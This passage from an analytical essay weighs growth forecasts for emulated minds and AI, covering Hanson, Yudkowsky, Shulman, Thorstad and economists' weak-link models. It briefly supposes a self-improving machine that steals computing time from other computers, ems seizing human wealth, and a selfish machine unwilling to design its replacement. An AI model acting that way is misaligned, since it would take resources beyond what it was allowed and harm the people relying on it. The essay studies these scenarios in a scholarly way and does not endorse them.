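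Hanson's reason for stopping there is sound, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how long minds would stay unchanged. He allowed that the em economy might reach an even faster growth mode within a few years. If output doubled every month, it would double 36 times in three years, so even a short period of copying unchanged minds could include enormous growth.

### Whether copied minds would stay unchanged

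Yudkowsky doubted that there would be a copy-only era. In comments on Hanson's 2008 post, he argued that engineers who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would know enough to upgrade it. In the same exchange, Carl Shulman asked Hanson to imagine a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, each running at a thousand times human speed. In a month they would do some 83 million years of work. Shulman found it hard to believe that they would fail to build a better mind from scratch, especially with working emulations to experiment on. Hanson replied that his post assumed emulations without other forms of machine intelligence, and that other scenarios needed their own analysis. He described his post fairly, but did not address whether the copies would build a better mind.

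Shulman also showed that growth could accelerate while every mind stayed the same. He considered a project whose emulated researchers work on making emulation cheaper:

growth of s = h × e

Here s is the research done so far, in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware and e is the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run. As s rises, the researchers find better ways to run emulations, which raises e. If e doubles whenever s doubles, each doubling of s takes as long as the last. If e rises by less, each doubling takes longer and progress eventually becomes very slow. If e more than doubles, progress accelerates. The researchers themselves do not become cleverer. Hanson objected mainly to Shulman's further claim that one project could use this loop to get far ahead of its rivals. He argued that anyone with money can invest in research.

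*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an employer could save an em when it is rested and interested, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. People work much better in that state than when they are tired or bored, and Shulman thought this method might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. This one-time gain would raise output but not permanently raise its growth rate.

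Hanson expected more from experiments. A firm could train a million copies of the same em in different ways, keep the best performers and start the next round from them. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the em impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, even if nobody understood why. The quality of the minds, which a copy-only model holds fixed, would then start to rise through trial and error. The methods that Hanson's scenario needs for mass copying would also make the minds easier to change.

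All of this requires ems that accept deletion. Shulman therefore expected competition to favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Employers could test copies exhaustively for loyalty and replace them from a saved state before their values drifted. Such a group could also agree to limit its own numbers. Otherwise, copies of an improved em would compete their wage down to the cost of running them, leaving little money to pay for the next improvement.

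Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values are hard to maintain and that people already coordinate well through property, contracts and trade. An em could agree to the terms of its life before being copied, including that its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running. Constant resetting would also discard what copies learn in different specialised jobs, since there may be no way to merge that learning back into one mind. His reply is persuasive about very large groups of copies, and he accepted that copies of the same highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers. But he did not dispute that firms would experiment on copies, and experiments are a greater threat to the assumption of unchanged minds.

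### The one-month doubling time

In the 2012 talk, Hanson said that an em economy could double every month or week, or even faster. In the book, he settled on one month. The main case of his 1998 model gives a doubling time of 18 months, so the faster forecast needs separate support. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted and attacked the book's two arguments for it in a 2016 review on Econlib.

One argument for fast growth is that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Caplan objected that real economies have hundreds of bottlenecks that a printer does not, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources. And if ems were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual pace. His objection is strong, because the printer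 example assumes a ready supply of materials and power and doesn't show how fast anyone could build a chip factory. Hanson's production function can't show whether bottlenecks would limit growth either, because it multiplies the inputs together, so enough of one can always make up for a shortage of another.

The other argument extends the pattern of past growth modes. Caplan gave it no weight because, he argued, almost all fantastic claims are false. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. But he offered no model to support that figure, and under Hanson's assumptions growth more than doubles even if people keep a fifth of labour's role.

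Caplan also questioned how much anyone knows about the minds that employers would copy. He expected employers who could choose a few hundred people out of billions to choose the most robot-like, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life. Hanson bases much of the book on how people typically behave, and such ems would be far from typical. This weakens his case for considering only human minds, since what he knows about people in general might not apply to these ems. It weakens the growth forecast less, because docile workaholics would presumably produce more than other people.

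A further objection is that ems might seize human wealth. Hanson compared people in an em economy to retirees, who do no work but whose property nobody seizes. Caplan replied that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over a single human year would be about 40 percent. The calculation assumes that each generation's risk is independent, which might not be true under a stable legal system, but it shows how much human prosperity in Hanson's scenario depends on ems continuing to respect property.

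### What the model leaves out

Yudkowsky argues that Hanson's growth forecast is too low because it leaves out better minds, and he is right about the direction of the error. An investor who can buy either another copy or an improved mind will buy the improved mind only if it pays better, so adding the option should not normally lower growth. The size of the error depends on the cost of improving minds, which the growth model does not include. If improvements are very expensive, investors will rarely choose them and Hanson's figure will be nearly right.

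Hanson's paper lists further reasons why it may underestimate growth. In the model, technology does not improve faster when the economy grows faster, except in the learning-by-doing version, and nobody invents new kinds of jobs. But other assumptions raise the estimate, such as that computer prices keep halving every two years for as long as the growth lasts and that no essential input runs short. A forecaster who corrected only for better minds would therefore leave in errors that raise the estimate. Hanson replies that a factor he left out need not be negligible, which is a good defence of the model as an answer to what copying alone could do, but a weaker defence of the book's one-month doubling time as a prediction.

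### Copies of AI researchers

Engineers have since made much more progress with machine learning than with scanning brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that this makes Hanson's scenario look less likely. The argument from copying still applies, because a developer can also run many copies of a trained AI model. But such a model does not come from a scan of a person's brain, so Hanson's reason for expecting it to behave like a person no longer holds.

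William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made the recent version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that, on the trends of early 2025, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched the total effort of human researchers. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year.

The 25 is the product of two factors. The hardware available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, which allows 2.5 times as many copies even if the models do not change. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability also falls about tenfold a year, so the same hardware can run ten times as many copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse base the second figure on prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Less than three years later, a model that scored better on MMLU, a broad test of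 knowledge, cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop.

Both factors increase the number of copies, but only the 2.5 comes from more hardware to run them on. The tenfold factor comes from better models and accounts for about 3.3 of the 4.6 doublings in each year's growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse link it to effective training compute, which combines a threefold yearly improvement in training algorithms with a 4.5-fold yearly increase in the computing power used for training, so this factor also depends partly on more hardware.

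MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold estimate leaves out gains from smarter AI researchers, because it assumes that developers use all progress in training to run models of the same quality more cheaply, and all extra hardware to run more copies. It also leaves out improvements made after training, such as better prompting and use of tools. Anthropic informally estimates that these add another threefold a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that developers would often do better with smarter models than with more copies, since in some fields exceptional people are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues, despite similar brains and schooling. They therefore treat 25-fold as a minimum, much as Yudkowsky would treat Hanson's growth rate.

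The evidence for the tenfold factor is weaker than the precise prices suggest, because prices depend on competition and profit margins as well as running costs. A cheap model that matches an older one on a test of knowledge may not match it as a researcher. Still, if the cost of machine labour fell tenfold a year, instead of halving every two years as Hanson assumed, his equation would give a doubling time of about three months. Growth that fast would also require machines that could do physical work, and the cost of robots has not fallen nearly as fast as tenfold a year.

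MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that AI research effort is growing about 600 times faster than human research effort. They get this by dividing a yearly increase of 2,400 percent by one of 4 percent. At those rates, AI effort doubles about 80 times as often as human effort.

They then put this growth into an idea production function. To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Even that scenario depends on better software, because they assume the hardware for running models only doubles each year. Hardware growth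 alone would multiply research effort about a thousandfold in a decade, which meets the 600-fold requirement but falls well short of the 10,000-fold one.

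## The case that faster, larger and redesigned minds change the forecast

If a firm could run a million copies of John von Neumann, as Shulman imagined, some of them would presumably try to build a better mind than von Neumann's. The intelligence-explosion argument is that, if they succeeded, the new mind could take over the work and might do it better than they had, and its successor might do better still.

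### Good's argument as premises

I. J. Good developed the argument in stages. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that machines would take over every problem in science and technology. Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Later writers quote a passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably"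 follow.

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Designing minds is intellectual work, so a mind that is better at intellectual work is also better at designing minds.
2. People will build a machine whose mind is better than their own.
3. Each improvement in the designer leads to a large enough improvement in the minds it designs.
4. Each round of redesign is quick enough, and nothing stops the process.

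If all four premises are true, machines will soon far exceed human intelligence. Premise 2 contradicts the fixed-mind assumption, but a forecaster can accept it and still reject the conclusion. A single better design would raise the quality of researchers once, much as schooling does in Jones's illustration, and growth would then slow again. The rise would sustain itself only if premises 3 and 4 were also true, and Good's passage gives no reason to believe either.

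The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called premise 3 the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more capable than the last, the machines are nearly 14,000 times as capable as the first after a hundred generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, they never become more than about 21 percent better than the first. Chalmers thought critics would do best to attack this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed when none of the commentators in a special journal issue on his paper concentrated on it.

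The thesis concerns only the size of each gain. Chalmers treats a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster and faster, as a separate process that may or may not accompany an intelligence explosion. He doesn't require intelligence to become infinite either.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or person. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far cleverer. As research inputs, these forms correspond to the speed, number and quality of minds.

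Hanson's em economy already includes large numbers of fast minds, so his disagreement with believers in an intelligence explosion is mostly about the quality of those minds. But Bostrom argued that each of these three forms of superintelligence (number, speed and quality) could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A forecaster who expects huge numbers of very fast copies therefore needs a reason to think they would fail to design a better mind, or would take a long time to do so.

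### Feedback between researchers and computers

The simplest feedback calculation changes only the speed of minds. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the researchers then start running on those computers as software. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they get through the next 18 months of work in 9 months of calendar time, and the 18 months after that in 4.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

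18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Yudkowsky, who sets out this calculation, also gives it as a differential equation. If s is the speed of computers compared with the start and t is the time in months, the equation is:

ds/dt = (ln 2 ÷ 18) × s²

One factor of s appears because a given amount of research raises speed by a given percentage, and the other because the researchers do s times as much research each month. The solution is s = 1 ÷ (1 − t × ln 2 ÷ 18), which becomes infinite after 18 ÷ ln 2 months, or about 26 months. The sum comes to 36 months because it assumes the researchers move to faster computers only after each full doubling, while the equation assumes they benefit from every small improvement immediately.

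Yudkowsky calls the calculation "fully naive" and does not believe either figure. He doubts that real progress would follow even roughly this curve before it reached physical limits. Researchers who think faster also still have to wait for experiments and machinery. He concludes only that research should go substantially faster if researchers can use their results to speed up their own thinking. He also doubts that this loop would matter much in practice, because he expects better designs to matter more than speed. He points out that the species that dominates the planet does not have the fastest neurons. He uses speed as his example because faster minds are easier to imagine than cleverer ones.

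An earlier calculation gets the same kind of explosion from copies. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines as capable as human computer scientists. Training the first one is expensive, but its memory can be copied cheaply into the next. His model has two equations, here with m for yearly spending:

yearly increase in c = m × x

growth rate of x = 0.173 × c

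Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. With c at 1, computing power per dollar doubles every four years, as Solomonoff thought it was doing at the time. Adding machines to the community speeds up this doubling, so the same spending buys more machines.

Annual spending, m, is measured as the fraction of the original community it could match at the starting prices. If m is 1, the community becomes infinite in under five years. This takes about eleven years if m is 0.1, and between 21 and 22 if m is 0.01. Solomonoff thought that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later, when an m of 0.1 would require $10 million a year. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he still expected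 the community to grow at least a hundredfold in eleven years if m was 0.1.

This is a copy-only model, in which no mind gets cleverer and the explosion comes from greater numbers and cheaper hardware. Solomonoff reconsidered this after he finished the paper. Human scientists must share their ideas in words, but the parts of one large mind could share everything. He therefore expected that making a machine n times as large would increase its scientific productivity by much more than a factor of n.

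Bostrom's model covers improvement of any kind:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design work, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that work needed for one more unit of intelligence. If a machine does its own design work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, so its intelligence grows exponentially as long as recalcitrance stays constant. Bostrom went further and assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent needs half as much work for the next unit. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad reports the results for a machine that starts by contributing as much design work as people do, and whose intelligence people alone could double every 18 months. Its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches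 a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In all these models, the result depends on how much minds gain in ability when they work on improving themselves. Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky describes three cases for minds, where k is the return on reinvestment.

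With k below 1, the gains soon level off. Suppose the improvement a mind can make grows only with the logarithm (base 10) of the work it puts in. A thousand units of work then bring a gain of 3. Adding that gain to the original work and repeating the process raises the gain only to 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this scenario, engineers can build a machine as clever as von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish little more than one, and hiring people is cheaper. Faster chips also stop being worth the cost of new factories.

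With k slightly above 1, the gains compound steadily, as they have in the world economy. The first capable AI systems do a small part of the world's intellectual work. As they get cheaper they do more of it, and growth gradually rises to a higher rate. No single system contributes much of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

If k is well above 1 and each round of improvement is short, intelligence grows explosively. A machine rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other computers, and uses each gain to find the next.

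Fermi's reactor also shows why the length of a round matters as much as the gain. Its k was 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled only every two minutes because a small fraction of them emerge late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks an AI system would prefer improvements that don't have to wait for a new chip factory. A gain of 0.1 percent an hour, compounded hourly for a year, comes to more than 6,000-fold, compared with a hundredfold for an investment that takes the whole year to return that much.

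He expects a self-improving mind either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with few minds in between making slow, steady progress. He reasons that any mind able to make real progress gets better at making more. This prediction is about a machine working alone, and is less informative about AI systems that improve with help from large human staffs, because people can keep such a system improving long after it would have got stuck by itself.

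Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting an explosion come partly from human evolution and partly from how badly people think. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they write computer programs with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows. He concludes that a better design than the human brain is possible, and he sees no reason why minds should suddenly become harder to improve just beyond the human level. These are good reasons to accept premise 2 but weaker support for premise 3, because a design can have many flaws and still be very hard to improve.

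### Better minds compared with more minds

Given a fixed amount of computing power, Yudkowsky ranks the ways of using it as follows:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

He ranks speed above quantity because some work has to happen in sequence, and he ranks size above quantity for a similar reason. Splitting one processor into ten parts that can exchange only a little information helps with no problem and hurts with many. Ten times as many researchers, each with a brain a fifth the normal size, would have twice as much brain in total, but he doubts that they would get more done. He expects researchers with brains four times the normal size to achieve far more than four times as many ordinary researchers would. He admits to "considerable handwaving" here, and there is little solid evidence about what happens when a brain gets more neurons but keeps the same design.

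Yudkowsky ranks quality highest mainly because of his comparison between people and chimpanzees. He also notes that, in any area of computing with visible progress, new algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually outperform ten-year-old algorithms on a new one.

Most of these comparisons are plausible, but they leave out the cost of improving a design, as does Yudkowsky's criticism of Hanson's model. They also include no numbers, as Yudkowsky concedes. A forecaster can therefore use the ranking to decide which terms to add to a growth model, but not to set their values.

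### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that intelligence is a single quantity and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth afterwards. The hypothesis he attacks requires intelligence to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, perhaps as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He argues that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it. His verdict has softened slightly since Thorstad (2022), a working paper also called *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which described the growth assumptions as "implausible". The published version calls them "undersupported".

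Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easily caught fish go first. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15 percent. Thorstad also cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that the effort needed to double chip density rose eighteenfold. He argues that machines would meet the same difficulty because it comes from the problems, not from whoever works on them.

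He is right that cleverer researchers still face this problem. But the researchers in the feedback argument also get more productive, so the result depends on which effect is larger. The 36-month calculation can include rising difficulty through β. In the table, each doubling of speed makes the next one 2^β times as hard, while the researchers work twice as fast.

| Idea difficulty (β) | First four doublings, in months | Time to infinite speed |
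|---|---|---|
| 0, as in the original calculation | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 36 months |
| 0.2, as for computer chips | 18, 10.3, 5.9, 3.4 | 42 months |
| 1 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | never |
| 3, as for the US economy | 18, 72, 288, 1,152 | never |

The kind of rising difficulty that made chips 18 times as hard to improve delays the explosion by only six months, but a β of 3 makes it fizzle out. Premise 3 can therefore still hold when research productivity falls, provided that difficulty rises more slowly than the researchers' output. This condition is less demanding than the proportionality thesis, which it replaces. Data on chips, drugs and crops can't show whether the design of minds meets it.

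Thorstad's second obstacle is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Some software might be close to the best possible, and new hardware requires mines, power plants and factories. A single bottleneck could end an explosion. But a forecast that assumed fixed minds could still be wrong, since research at ten times the present pace would be a very large change.

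His third obstacle is physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them, and each new chip plant costs billions of dollars. All this could slow progress considerably, but the limits on the speed of thought are distant. Yudkowsky points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He calculates that physics would allow thought at least a million times faster than the brain's. So physical limits are better evidence about how long improvement would take than about where it would have to stop.

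The last obstacle is that intelligence may improve much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million-fold, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of games, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

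Part of this result depends on the choice of scale. A fixed lead in rating points gives a chess player the same chance of winning at any level, so a program whose rating rises steadily keeps multiplying its odds of beating the original program. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure of intelligence. For a growth forecast, they could reasonably propose the amount of research done per year. On that measure, running the same mind twice as fast provides twice as much thinking, even though the mind is no more intelligent. The objection therefore matters little for calculations based on speed or copies, such as Solomonoff's, but much more for forecasts in which larger computers produce cleverer minds.

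### The evidence from Turing and Moore's law

Thorstad then examines the support that Chalmers and Bostrom offer for rapid growth. Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that the difference in ability between them was small, yet Turing helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that gains stay proportionate through many rounds of improvement. It is also not clearly an example of the thesis, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet much worse at designing computers, and the machines he designed could not design anything.

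This criticism succeeds, and it affects premise 1 as well as premise 3. A machine that is better than people at most intellectual work might still be worse than them at designing minds. The argument is easy to repair, because it needs only a machine that is good at designing minds, and developers can aim for that directly. But anyone who repairs it this way must measure design ability and can no longer rely on tests of general intelligence.

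Bostrom gave several reasons to expect recalcitrance to stay low. Engineers could simplify the first emulation after getting it working, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or buy more hardware. Thorstad considers these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long enough. Bostrom also suggested that only one clever insight might be missing, or that a system might start improving itself rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad thinks these suggestions restate the conclusion without supporting it. He has a point in both cases, because showing that a process could start quickly doesn't show that it would keep going.

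Bostrom's only historical evidence was Moore's law. He supposed that a roughly constant amount of design work had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance was falling. Thorstad answers that the work increased eighteenfold, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

Thorstad's conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the work needed to add one more unit, and each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before. Over the twenty-one doublings that Bloom and colleagues studied, transistor density rose about two million-fold while the work per doubling rose 18-fold, so the work per added transistor fell by a factor of about 100,000. Thorstad's conclusion holds only if intelligence rises by a roughly fixed amount with each doubling of hardware. His case against Bostrom therefore depends on the claim that intelligence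 grows more slowly than hardware, and the increase in work per doubling adds little support.

### Replies and surviving premises

*Summary* (Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad and rileyharris, 2024) presented the argument on a discussion forum, where several readers challenged it. Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI replied that standard growth models with strongly diminishing returns still predict accelerating growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and the economy can invest its output in more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, that they were one of five reasons for doubt, and that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Matthew Barnett saw no real distinction between the two, because economists generally regard new technology as the main cause of long-run growth.

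Thorstad doubts that machines will become a thousand times as intelligent as people, and the growth models don't show that they will. But a growth forecaster doesn't need a change that large. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed using "singularity" for an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26 percent a year. Thorstad's paper gives much less reason to doubt growth that fast, and a copy-only model might be enough to produce it.

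Another commenter, calebp, argued that the inputs to AI progress can replace one another. Developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. RobertM thought that the argument from bottlenecks would also have ruled out superhuman chess programs, which already exist. His examples show that engineers have overcome bottlenecks in narrow fields, but not how quickly anyone could do so across all of AI research, where each generation of systems depends on the last.

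The first of the four premises holds if it refers to design ability instead of general intelligence. The second is plausible because the human brain has many design flaws and slow parts, and none of Thorstad's five reasons counts strongly against a modest improvement on the brain. This is enough to make the fixed-mind assumption unsafe for a forecast covering a century.

The argument can keep the third premise only as a condition. Almost no evidence supports Chalmers's version, in which gains are always proportionate. Evidence from chips supports the weaker version, in which difficulty rises more slowly than research output, for improvements in speed, but neither side has comparable evidence about redesign.

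The fourth premise is the least secure. The 36-month calculation counts only thinking time, so a researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast finishes in a thousandth of the time. If a chip factory takes three years to build and a training run takes three months, most of that advantage disappears, no matter how capable the researcher is.

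## The case that other inputs limit what better minds can add

Waiting for a chip factory to be built only delays growth. Many economists raise the more serious objection that production also takes materials, energy, land, machines and physical work. If these can't keep pace with thought, even unlimited thinking adds only a limited amount to output. An economist can therefore expect AI systems to become far cleverer than people and still forecast moderate growth for decades.

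Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI developers to this objection. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and could well speed up growth, but he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

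### Complementary tasks and the Baumol effect

Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, as more flour does for an oven. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, the scarce input limits total output.

Jones's extreme case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. He also mentions the machines the company ASML builds to make computer chips.

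Suppose a hospital has 100 staff. Each patient needs one blood test and one day of nursing, and each staff member can do either job for ten patients a day. With 50 people testing and 50 nursing, the hospital treats 500 patients a day. New equipment lets each tester handle a hundred patients a day. The hospital moves most of its testers to nursing and treats 909 patients, an increase of 82 percent. A second tenfold improvement in testing brings the total to 990, a gain of 9 percent, and a third adds less than 1 percent. By then almost everyone is a nurse, and only better nursing could raise the total much.

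The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, is that the work that improves fastest takes up a shrinking share of labour and spending, so economic growth depends increasingly on the work that hardly improves. That work also gets more expensive, because employers must raise the pay of workers such as nurses to keep them from leaving for industries where productivity has risen.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treating AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. In their model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, growth can stay limited even when machines take over nearly every task, because the few remaining tasks are essential. This helps explain how automation could continue for so long without changing the growth rate or the division of income between workers and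 owners of capital. The model also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

### A ceiling on output from unlimited thought

A small model shows how low the limit could be. Let C be cognition, meaning all the thinking that goes into production, and X everything else:

Y = (0.6 × C^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.4 × X^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Both inputs start at 1, so output Y also starts at 1. The weight of 0.6 is an illustrative choice, and at the start it equals the share of income that pays for cognition. With σ at 0.5 the equation simplifies:

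Y = 1 ÷ (0.6 ÷ C + 0.4 ÷ X)

Doubling cognition raises output to 1.43, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 2.17. As C grows without limit, 0.6 ÷ C shrinks to nothing, which leaves 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. Unlimited cognition therefore raises output only 2.5-fold. For other values of σ below 1, the ceiling is:

highest output = (1 − 0.6)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| σ | Output with 10 times the cognition | With 1,000 times | With unlimited cognition |
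|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 3.2 | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 33 | about 3,800 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 63 | no ceiling |

The ceiling on output rises steeply as σ approaches 1 and disappears at 1, the value implied by Hanson's 1998 equation. But output may remain far below a high ceiling even after a large increase in cognition. With σ at 0.9, a thousandfold increase brings output to less than a hundredth of its maximum.

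Output can still grow rapidly for a time before it reaches a ceiling. A 2.5-fold rise adds less than 2 percentage points a year to growth if it takes fifty years, but it means growth of 20 percent a year if it takes five. The calculation also holds X at 1, although people whose thinking is no longer worth paying for might move into physical work. If they doubled X, the ceiling would double to 5.

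Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same bound to the US economy, using an industry's share of output as its weight. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. They assume that cognitive work earns half of all pay, or about a third of GDP. If AI did all of this work with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by just under a fifth at a σ of 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent, which corresponds to a σ of 0.2.

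### Evidence on how easily inputs replace one another

These results depend heavily on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3 based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A survey of that literature supports an average of 0.3, while newer estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. With a weight of 0.6, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 lifts the ceiling from 1.5-fold to about 8.5-fold. Jones and Tonetti argue that the true σ between tasks is lower than such estimates, because firms hand more tasks to machines when labour becomes expensive, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

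They also point to the share of US business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3 percent, even though the number of transistors on a chip has grown 50 million-fold since the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that its share of income fell while the economy used far more of it, as we would expect if σ is below 1.

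The case of computers is good evidence that a very large improvement in one input can add little to total output, but it is weaker evidence about better minds. Computers have mostly supplied calculation, and the scarce complement was human judgement about what to calculate. A machine with good judgement would add to that scarce input, so its share of income need not fall as the computers' share did. None of the studies of capital and labour measured such an input.

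In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus reasoned that if information technology could easily replace other inputs, productivity growth should be speeding up and a rising share of income should be going to capital, especially computers and software. He tested for these signs, found most of them missing, and concluded that a singularity was not near. Jones and Tonetti's figures are similarly mixed. Capital's share of US business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, but the share going to computers fell, and income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

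Tests like these can detect an acceleration that has already begun. They would give little warning if AI took over a new kind of work quickly, because the historical data come from a time when people still did that work.

### Growth while weak links remain

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how quickly weak links have disappeared. In their model, either people or machines can perform each task, and firms switch to machines once machines become cheaper. They estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, and that people hardly improved at all. They suggest that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than a graduate was in 1950. Their estimates therefore support the fixed-mind assumption for the past.

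They then estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Most growth came from extending machines to more tasks, because the Baumol effect soon limited the gains from improving them at the old ones.

To make this estimate, Jones and Tonetti took the unusual step of asking an OpenAI research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually advanced at half the measured rate, the minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The general account may still be right, but the numbers taken from it depend heavily on this measurement.

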